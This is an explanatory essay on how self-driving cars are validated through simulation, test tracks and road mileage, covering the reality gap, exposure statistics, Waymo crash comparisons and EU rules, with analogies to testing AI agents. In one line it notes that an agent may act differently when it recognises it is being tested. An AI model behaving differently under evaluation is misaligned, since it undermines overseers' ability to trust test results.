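# What autonomous driving validation shows about the cost of realistic simulation for AI agents

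## Self-driving cars, AI agents and simulated tests

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer supplies some or all of the road, the traffic and the sensor readings. In simulation, a developer can repeat a dangerous situation many times without endangering anyone. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that real driving alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. But a simulated road is only a model of a real one, and it costs money both to make the model good enough and to check whether it is.

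A general AI agent is a model that carries out varied tasks over many steps by using tools, software and messages. One such agent might process benefit claims for a public office. Testing it on real claimants would put their income at risk, so its developers have good reason to build a simulated office first. Developers of self-driving cars have been making similar choices between real and simulated tests for about fifteen years.

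### How a self-driving car works

A self-driving car's work divides roughly into sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensors collect raw readings. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's robotaxi company, lists cameras, radar, external audio receivers and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software uses those readings to identify objects and their positions and speeds, such as a parked van 20 metres ahead. Planning software predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path and speed. Control software converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

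Engineers can build these as separate modules or train one neural network, called an end-to-end system, to turn sensor readings into driving commands. Many designs fall somewhere between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer architecture that combines camera, lidar and radar data in one large model and adds a language-and-vision component for slower reasoning about unusual scenes. The design affects what a simulator has to provide. With a modular system, a tester can give the planner a correct list of objects and skip simulating the sensors. An end-to-end system has no such list, so the tester needs convincing images.

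Developers design a self-driving car for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. The definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes geography and time of day among the possible limits. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several other definitions but not this one. A narrow domain makes simulation cheaper, because a car that never operates in snow doesn't need to be tested in simulated snow.

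### A pedestrian behind a van

On 23 January 2026, an empty self-driving Waymo struck a 9-year-old pedestrian near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to that account, the girl got out of a car queuing near the school and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her. She reported minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact.

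The cheapest way to test new driving software on such an event is log replay, in which the tester plays back a recording of the real drive. This shows whether the new perception software detects the pedestrian, and how early. Basic log replay is an open-loop test, meaning that nothing the software does changes what comes next. If the new version brakes half a second sooner than the old one, the recording still shows the street from the old car's position, further forward, so from then on the software receives images it would not have seen on a real drive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop evaluation as inexpensive and reproducible, but unable to measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or recovery from a mistake.

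In a closed-loop test, the simulated world responds to what the driving software does. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) sets up almost exactly the van scene in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A large van hides the pedestrian completely, or a smaller vehicle hides part of the pedestrian's body. In one variant, the pedestrian is briefly visible before disappearing behind the vehicle. The software controls the car's speed. When it brakes, the simulator generates the next image from the car's new position, so the tester can see whether the car stops in time. The accuracy of that result depends on how realistic the simulated brakes, images and pedestrian are.

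Open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree more often on some benchmarks than on others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between a planning-aware open-loop score and a closed-loop driving score. But the open-loop benchmark covers only four seconds at a time, and the paper suggests that deviations too small to matter in four seconds can compound over a route of several minutes, for instance when a car misses a green light. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that some systems still rank in a different order on the two kinds of test, and it treats good open-loop scores as proxy evidence only.

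In a partial form of log replay, the tested car moves freely while all the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If the car correctly brakes for the pedestrian, the vehicle behind may hit it because that vehicle had no reason to brake in the recording. *AETHER* (2026) found that, across 656 paired test episodes, collisions that were not the tested planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 once the surrounding vehicles could react. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Under replay, crashes caused by the recording had counted against the software. *AETHER* did not test whether the reactive vehicles drive like real ones.

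Unlike recordings of real driving, a simulator can react to what the car does, but its images are artificial. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, contains both recorded and simulated data, and its closed-loop tests use only the simulated data.

### Putting real parts in the loop

Testers can replace pieces of the simulation with real equipment. The names for these arrangements say what is real:

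- In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and everything else is simulated, including the van, the pedestrian and the car's own brakes. An earlier stage, model-in-the-loop, uses a simplified model of the software as well.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the final software runs on the electronic unit that will go into the car, and a simulator feeds it signals. This can reveal that the unit sends the brake command too late.
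- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on a track or a test bed while its software receives a partly or wholly virtual scene. The tyres and brakes are real, and the pedestrian cannot be hurt.

Mixed reality adds more realism by inserting the virtual pedestrian into the car's live camera and lidar data, so the street, the light and the sensor noise are also real. The next stages are a test track with a physical dummy and then public roads.

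Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a label such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" does not specify which parts of a test are real. They record this separately for six parts: the scene, the other road users, perception, the car's estimate of its own position, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer with its driving software.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the same situation in the real world. It can have mundane causes. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests that were run on a track and then repeated in simulation. The driving software would not start from the real car's exact position in the simulator, so the researchers had to shift the starting point slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because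 the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

A gap between simulation and reality can mislead a tester. The simulation may miss failures that occur in reality, which gives the tester false confidence, or it may raise false alarms by producing failures that would not occur in reality.

Both can follow from a modest error in how the simulator models the brakes. A car at 17 mph is moving at 7.6 metres per second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the figure that the European rules assume for most automated vehicles when another road user cuts in, it needs v²/2a, or about 4.8 metres, to stop once the brakes are fully on. If the simulator understates that distance by 12%, giving 4.2 metres, and a pedestrian is 4.5 metres ahead, the simulated car stops just short of her but the real car hits her at about 4 mph. If the simulator overstates the distance by 12% instead, the simulated car hits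 a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, although the real car would stop in time.

The 12% comes from a measurement, though on a much smaller vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car with a real camera and depth sensor around indoor tracks, then repeated the runs with different parts simulated. They tested a modular system that finds obstacles by lidar and an end-to-end system that steers from camera images. On an easy course every run succeeded in every kind of test. The harder courses gave these numbers of failed runs:

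| System and course | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The pure simulation gave false confidence in the top and bottom rows and false alarms in the middle row. No single safety margin would correct for this gap, because the same simulator erred in opposite directions for the same end-to-end system, depending on the room. The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run, both simulated and real. The clean simulated sensor data had hidden the perception fault.

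These are very small samples from a toy-sized car avoiding stationary objects, so the failure rates are weak evidence about road vehicles. The results do show that improving the physics can leave the main problem unsolved. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the end-to-end system had a real chassis and real brakes, but it still failed all five trials because the images were artificial.

False confidence is the more dangerous error because nobody looks for a fault that the test did not show. False alarms mostly waste engineers' time, but they can do more harm if a team keeps adjusting the software until the alarms stop, which fits it to the simulator's quirks.

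### The office as a test environment

A general agent works in an institutional environment, much as a self-driving car works on the road. This environment consists of the people, rules, records, permissions and software that the agent encounters in an organisation. For example, a claimant writes to an agent that processes benefit claims to say that her employer has cut her hours. The agent opens her record, compares it with payroll data, looks up the current income rules, asks her for a missing payslip and drafts a decision, which an authorised caseworker must sign.

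Log replay has the same problem with AI agents as with self-driving cars. A tester can give the agent last year's case file, but if the agent asks the claimant something the original caseworker never asked, the file won't contain the answer. A closed-loop test needs someone or something to reply. A second language model can play the claimant, and a tool simulator (a language model that writes the responses an agent's tool calls would have received) can stand in for the payroll database. The closest equivalent to vehicle-in-the-loop testing would be connecting the agent to a copy of the office's real software filled with invented claimants.

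Both errors also carry over. If the simulated claimants always attach the right document and describe their circumstances clearly, the agent may pass the test and then fail with real claimants who do neither. If the simulated database omits a record that the real one would return, the agent may wrongly refuse a claim in the test that it would approve in the office. An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness.

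Braking distance follows a formula, and an engineer can measure it on a test track in an afternoon, but there is no comparable formula for how a worried person answers a letter about her rent.

### What realism costs

A simulation takes work to build, run, check against reality and keep up to date. The model-car experiment gives a rough idea of the first three. Lambertenghi and colleagues built their simulator by reconstructing two rooms in a game engine, with high-resolution photographs of the floors and a virtual copy of the depth sensor. It needed only a desktop computer to run at about 80 frames a second. Even for a toy car in two rooms, checking the simulator took more than 20 hours of real driving under a motion-capture system accurate to less than a millimetre, and all the tests together took more than 185 hours.

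Running costs grow when results vary, because each scenario has to be run more than once. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports differences of about five points in driving score between closed-loop runs of the same model. With the benefits agent, every message from a simulated claimant requires another paid call to a language model.

Checking a simulator is probably the easiest part to skimp on, because the simulator produces results even if nobody has checked it. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap in driving. Nearly all report some validation or measurement, but only 61 combine different types of measures, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Even combining them does not show which differences between simulation and reality change whether a system passes a test.

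A simulation needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's 2022 rules require a manufacturer that relies on simulation for approval to document what changed in each release, store every version that produced certification data and maintain a handbook of evidence throughout the simulation's life. A simulated office would need similar maintenance because benefit rules, forms and software all change. If it still applies last year's income limits, it will mark correct decisions as wrong.

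No developer can make every part of a simulation realistic, and different claims depend on different parts. The same European rules require a car to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. Testing whether a car can do this requires accurate simulated brakes, detection delays and distances. The rules do not apply in California, and it is unclear whether Waymo's car would have met them in the Santa Monica collision, where the company's published figures show it slowing from about 17 mph to under 6. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the American road-safety regulator is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around it. That concerns the car's speed before the child came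 into view. A believable simulation of the school street would help answer that question far more than perfect simulated brakes would.

As with self-driving cars, how much realism is worth building into the benefits agent's tests depends on the claim being tested. To show that the agent can never issue a payment without a caseworker's signature, a developer mainly needs an accurate copy of the permissions system, and crude simulated claimants are enough. Showing that it treats confused claimants fairly requires simulating their confusion realistically, which is much harder to do and to check.

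## How many real tests a safety claim needs

Testing a claim about how often something goes wrong requires enough exposure, meaning real operation (miles, conversations or tasks) in which the failure could have appeared. Ten thousand uneventful miles are good evidence that a car does not crash every thousand miles, but almost no evidence about whether it kills someone every hundred million. Simulation has to fill the gap when a claim needs more exposure than a developer can afford.

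### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability r of a fatal crash in every mile, and one mile has no influence on the next. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − r and through n miles with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). After n miles without a fatal crash, the developer would like to claim that the true rate is below r. But the clean record could be luck, because a car whose rate is exactly r would produce the same record with probability e^(−rn). To make the claim with confidence C, the developer has to push that probability down to 1 − C:

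e^(−rn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million miles takes 3 million miles without a crash. The 95% means that a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would pass this test one time in twenty, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to US road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This assumes that the cars kill nobody during the test. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death, and to about 578 million if there are two.

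Test driving with no deaths only sets an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate itself takes far more driving, because precision depends on how many deaths the tester has counted. A count of x rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about √x, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count. Getting that margin down to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, that requires about 8.8 billion miles.

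Kalra and Paddock also asked what it would take to show that a car is 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For deaths the answer is 11 billion miles. If the car is only 5% better, it is 215 billion. They did the same sums for less serious outcomes:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
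|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given a clean run | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage falls from left to right because r is in the denominator. Americans reported about 70 injuries for every death, so a claim about injuries needs about one seventieth of the miles. A developer can reduce the mileage further by counting hard braking or near misses, which are more frequent than injuries. But the claim is then about those events, and somebody has to show separately that fewer of them means fewer deaths.

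The formula also assumes that the car has a single failure rate, but developers keep changing the software, and each version has its own rate. The old miles remain almost as useful as evidence if a change affects only the passenger's screen, but if it retrains the network that detects pedestrians, mileage alone doesn't show how useful they still are. A strict statistician would restart the count at zero. A developer who wants to count some of the old miles has to argue that the new version behaves like the old one in the ways that matter for safety, and the obvious way to check is to run both through the same situations in simulation. Kalra and Paddock also noted that as the cars get better, confirming each further change takes more miles because there are fewer failures to count.

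### What the road record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million, so the fleet averaged more than 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. RAND's hypothetical hundred cars would need a year to drive what Waymo now drives in about six weeks. RAND's estimates of how many miles are needed still hold, but Waymo's fleet could drive them much sooner than RAND estimated.

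Waymo compares its crashes on non-freeway roads with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. Differences that large reach statistical significance much sooner than the 20% improvement in RAND's example would.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and matched the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by place, day and hour. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) says that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it. The study found the following differences from human drivers, with 95% confidence intervals:

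| Outcome | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the same conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would or might have called the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

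Sixty-four crashes are enough to estimate an overall rate, but dividing them by type soon leaves too few to be useful. Only three involved cyclists, so the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer such crashes to nearly four times as many. Waymo's page covers more than five times the mileage and lists 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. The two sources count slightly different things, but the extra mileage clearly makes the cyclist comparison more informative.

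Waymo still has too little driving data to draw conclusions about some outcomes. Its cars have had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that chance could explain. Scanlon and colleagues found a clear overall reduction in serious or fatal injuries, but by time of day they could confirm a reduction only for certain late hours. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

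Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car stays unchanged throughout. A rough calculation shows that the conclusion depends on one or two crashes. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers on non-freeway urban roads were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which is about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's serious-or-fatal category contains about three crashes. If at most one of them was fatal, that would be significantly fewer than six. If two or three were, the difference would not be significant, because a driver with the average human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes in that distance about 15% of the time.

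All these totals pool miles from many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool products from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it is less helpful for judging the version now on the road.

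Suppose a new release doubles Waymo's rate of injury crashes from the present 0.67 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, which the fleet covers in about three weeks, the expected number of these crashes would be about 13 instead of about 7. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the change roughly two times in three. If the release doubled the rate of serious injuries instead, the expected number over the same distance would rise from about 0.1 to 0.2, which is too small a difference to notice. Waymo relies on a separate set of checks before each release, including simulation.

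### Arguments about the human benchmark

RAND treated the human crash rate as known, while warning that it was not. The US traffic death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and injuries and crashes were underreported. Crash rates also vary by place. Waymo found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A developer that wanted to match Boston's drivers would need about three times the miles that the national average implies.

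Unreported crashes are the most familiar problem. Until June 2025, self-driving car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often tell nobody about a dented bumper. The regulator has since raised its damage threshold to roughly the level at which drivers must call the police, but many drivers don't report crashes above that level either. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to raise its human benchmark for injuries to 3.77 per million miles. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Teoh and colleagues adjusted the self-driving data instead. They read the description of every incident and excluded the 78% that, in their judgement, a reasonable person would not have reported. This method is subjective, and they call it unsustainable as the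 number of incidents grows.

The choice of area can matter more than the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one from Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive and includes unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers a much wider urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the first benchmark and 76% fewer than the second. Because the benchmarks differ by a factor of about five, the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence for how many fewer.

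Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of their 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions in federal crash reports from all operators of automated driving systems. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human-driver crashes. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures cover how often a crash injures someone and don't measure how often cars crash.

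Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the seat. The airbag figures are the stronger evidence because they show a reduction of the same size. As a rough adjustment, if every driverless car had injured people as often as the occupied ones in Jang's data, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to about 59%.

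Jang also found that towing records make the automated cars look worse. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Operators send a tow truck whenever a car cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity for these fleets.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right benchmark. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that human driving sets far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Adjusting for time of day strengthens this objection. The share of miles driven overnight is four times as high for Waymo as for the average person, and human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times higher than usual, so Scanlon and colleagues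 raised the benchmark crash rate by 41% to 71%. The adjustment is fair if a robotaxi replaces whoever would otherwise be driving at that hour, but it keeps drunk drivers in the comparison.

Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Its collision avoidance studies do compare its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but they don't include an equivalent crash rate from the road.

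CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objected that robotaxis should be compared with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Insurance data partly address this. Waymo reports that over about 25 million miles, its cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Those reductions are close to the 88% and 92% found against all human-driven cars. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and claims are not quite the same as crashes.

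None of these objections comes close to reversing the result for injuries. A bigger limitation is that the result covers only Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, and without it nobody can calculate how often their cars crash. Even the independent study of Waymo had to use mileage supplied by the company.

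### Making dangerous events more frequent

Nearly all driving is uneventful, so if a tester waits for danger, most of the test driving will contain none. In importance sampling, the tester uses a simulator, or a test track with virtual traffic, to make dangerous events much more common than they are on real roads. The resulting crash rate is far too high, but the tester knows how much the frequency of each event was increased and can scale the result back down.

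In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously close on one in 10,000 ordinary drives, and the tested car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. If it never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is one per million drives. Counting the 96 crashes needed for a 20% margin of error would take 96 million ordinary drives. If the simulator instead stages a cut-in on every second drive, the car crashes once in 200 drives, and 96 crashes take only 19,200 drives. Because cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash in the final sum, which brings the estimate back to one per million. The test is 5,000 times faster and, if the inputs are right, equally precise.

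More generally, suppose a situation x has probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the test. The tester multiplies each crash in that situation by p(x)/q(x). The average of these weighted crashes equals the real crash rate for any q that is above zero in every situation where the car could crash.

The best-known demonstration is Feng and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to carry out dangerous manoeuvres when these would test the car most, and removed uneventful stretches from the training data to focus the learning on critical moments. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They claimed that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

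This kind of speed-up depends on the weights. In the example, the 1 in 10,000 has to come from observing real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as that, the true crash rate is also twice the estimate, and running more simulated drives won't reveal the mistake.

The method is also fast only for dangers the tester thought of. In the example, the factor of 5,000 applies only to crashes after a cut-in, and 9,600 of the 19,200 drives have no cut-in. Such drives are less common in the test than on the road, so a single crash in one of them would count as about two crashes, 10,000 times as much as a crash after a cut-in, and would dominate the estimate. Even if none of them crashes, 9,600 drives are too few to rule out a crash rate of one per million in ordinary drives, which takes 3 million drives by the exposure formula.

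Testers sometimes concentrate on dangerous events without calculating a rate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a collection of human crashes cannot include mistakes that only a self-driving car would make.

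### Pairing real tests with simulated ones

The other way to reduce the number of real tests needed is to run the same scenarios on the road and in simulation, then run many more in simulation only. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, applies this idea to driving using an old statistical technique called a control variate.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average closest distance between its car and other vehicles at intersections from 100 real drives. The estimate will be off partly because those drives happened to include unusually easy or difficult intersections. If the simulator gives a larger average distance for these 100 drives than for thousands of others, the real sample was probably easy, and the developer should adjust the real average downwards.

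Call the real result F and the simulated result for the same scenario G. With n paired tests and k further simulated ones, the adjusted estimate is

(average of F) − β × (average of G in the n pairs − average of G in the k others)

where β sets the size of the adjustment. If k is very large, the last average hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n

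This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G). Putting that value back in gives [Var(F) − Cov(F, G)² / Var(G)] / n. The correlation ρ between the paired results satisfies ρ² = Cov(F, G)² / (Var(F) Var(G)), so the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²) Var(F) / n

Without the simulator, the variance would have been Var(F)/n. Abundant simulation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of real tests, the developer can reach the same precision with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the real tests.

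With ρ = 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so 750 real tests can replace 1,000. With ρ = 0.9, it is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so 190 are enough. Most of the reduction comes at high values of ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the number of real tests by a quarter, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly halves the number that remain. By this measure, a developer who pays for only a moderately realistic simulator gets rather little for the money.

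Simulated results have to rise and fall with the real ones, but they don't have to be accurate. If the simulator always puts other vehicles two metres too close, the error cancels because the formula uses only differences between simulated results. In the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the modular system passed every purely simulated run on the harder course but failed half the real ones. Because the simulated results never varied, they had no correlation with the real ones, and pairing would not have reduced the number of real tests the team needed.

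Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving logs, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets and can show them from new camera positions. For intersections, they had 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated closest distance was 0.995. Pairing cut the variance by 83% and changed the estimate from 10.56 to 9.59. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision. With n paired drives and k additional simulated ones, the fraction of variance remaining is 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n), where ρ is the correlation. Unlimited simulation would have cut the variance by 99%, so the number of simulated drives limited the reduction.

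The method saved less in other cases. When open-loop simulation was used to predict closed-loop results, the correlation was about 0.43 for whether a car came within one second of a collision, so even unlimited open-loop runs would save only 18% of the closed-loop ones. For a four-legged robot trying to hold a set speed, simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, and the method saved almost nothing.

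Luo and colleagues raised weak correlations by training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the features of the scene. For the robot, this increased the correlation to 0.62. But the training used some of the paired tests, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, works similarly. A model labels a large set of cases, people label a small part of it, and the human labels are used to correct for the model's errors across the whole set. Luo and colleagues note that researchers have already used this method to reduce the human labelling needed to evaluate language models.

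### When the failures are rare

The high correlations in *Sim2Val* are for closest distance and for how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. Every drive produces a number for these, so 138 pairs are plenty for estimating ρ. Part of the agreement may come from the set-up, since the simulator rebuilt scenes the car had already driven and ran the same driving policy in them. A correlation for distances in everyday driving does not show whether the simulated car crashes when the real one does.

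Each test records only whether there was a crash. If crashes are rare and equally common in simulation and reality, ρ is almost equal to the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces. The developer needs real crashes to measure that share. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, 1,000 paired drives will probably include no real crashes, and ρ cannot be calculated.

Even ten real crashes would be too few to estimate precisely what share of real crashes a simulator can reproduce. If it reproduced nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Pairing would eliminate about 30% of the real tests at the bottom of that range and almost all of them at the top. At the American death rate, a developer would have to drive more than 900 million miles to see ten deaths.

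False alarms also lower the correlation. Suppose a simulator reproduces 90% of real crashes but produces ten times as many crashes as reality does. Then ρ is about 0.9/√10, or 0.28, and pairing saves only 8% of the real tests. Such a simulator might still be useful to an engineer looking for faults, because it misses few real crashes, but it helps little in estimating a crash rate.

Even with a good correlation, a claim about deaths would need a lot of real driving. At ρ = 0.9, RAND's 8.8 billion miles would be multiplied by 0.19, which still leaves about 1.7 billion. Waymo would need roughly nine years to drive that far at its recent pace, and it would replace its software many times in that period. Each replacement could also change ρ, because a simulator that reproduced the old version's mistakes may not reproduce the new one's.

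A tester could combine the two methods by pairing real and simulated tests on deliberately dangerous scenarios, where failures are common enough to count. A test track with a dummy pedestrian makes that possible without hurting anyone. The tester would have to weight the results as in importance sampling, because the pairing formula only works if all the tests come from the same mix of conditions as real use, and a set of dangerous scenarios has a different mix. Luo and colleagues leave that combination to future work. They also point out that their method estimates averages, and that testing for rare, severe outcomes and for known ways of failing remains a separate job.

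## When regulators and companies accept simulated evidence

In the EU, a developer who wants credit for simulated tests has to persuade a national authority that the simulator is good enough. That authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a step called type-approval. In the United States, developers mostly judge for themselves whether their simulators are good enough.

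### Tests that must be physical in the EU

The European Commission's 2022 rules accept evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but an authority may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone. A manufacturer can use simulation to support its safety argument, especially for situations that are hard to stage physically. It can't use simulation to replace a minimum list of physical tests, which the authority must carry out or witness:

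| Place | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| Test track | Keep its lane for at least five minutes; change lanes; stop for stationary cars, pedestrians, crossing cyclists and blocked lanes; avoid braking hard for a harmless object such as a manhole lid; follow a vehicle that brakes sharply; react when a vehicle cuts in, or swerves away and reveals an obstacle |
| Public road | Handle junctions and roundabouts; obey speed limits, traffic lights and stop orders from an officer; respond to people at crossings; adapt to temporary road works and access restrictions; use motorway entries, exits and toll stations; park |
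| Not specified | Drive around a car park where pedestrians may be hidden; join and leave a motorway; switch between human and automated driving at a standstill |

A vehicle doesn't have to take a test if the situation lies outside its operational design domain, so a shuttle that never uses motorways is exempt from the toll station test. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one particular run.

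Officers and road works are good candidates for real-road testing because an officer's gesture or an improvised row of cones has no standard form, and a simulated version contains only the variations its designer thought of. However, the rule on officers calls for "signal lights and/or" a stop ordered by an officer, so an authority could arguably test with traffic lights alone.

These physical tests provide little information about how often a car fails. If a car stops correctly for an officer in all ten trials, the result rules out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. The tests serve as spot checks on the manufacturer's other evidence.

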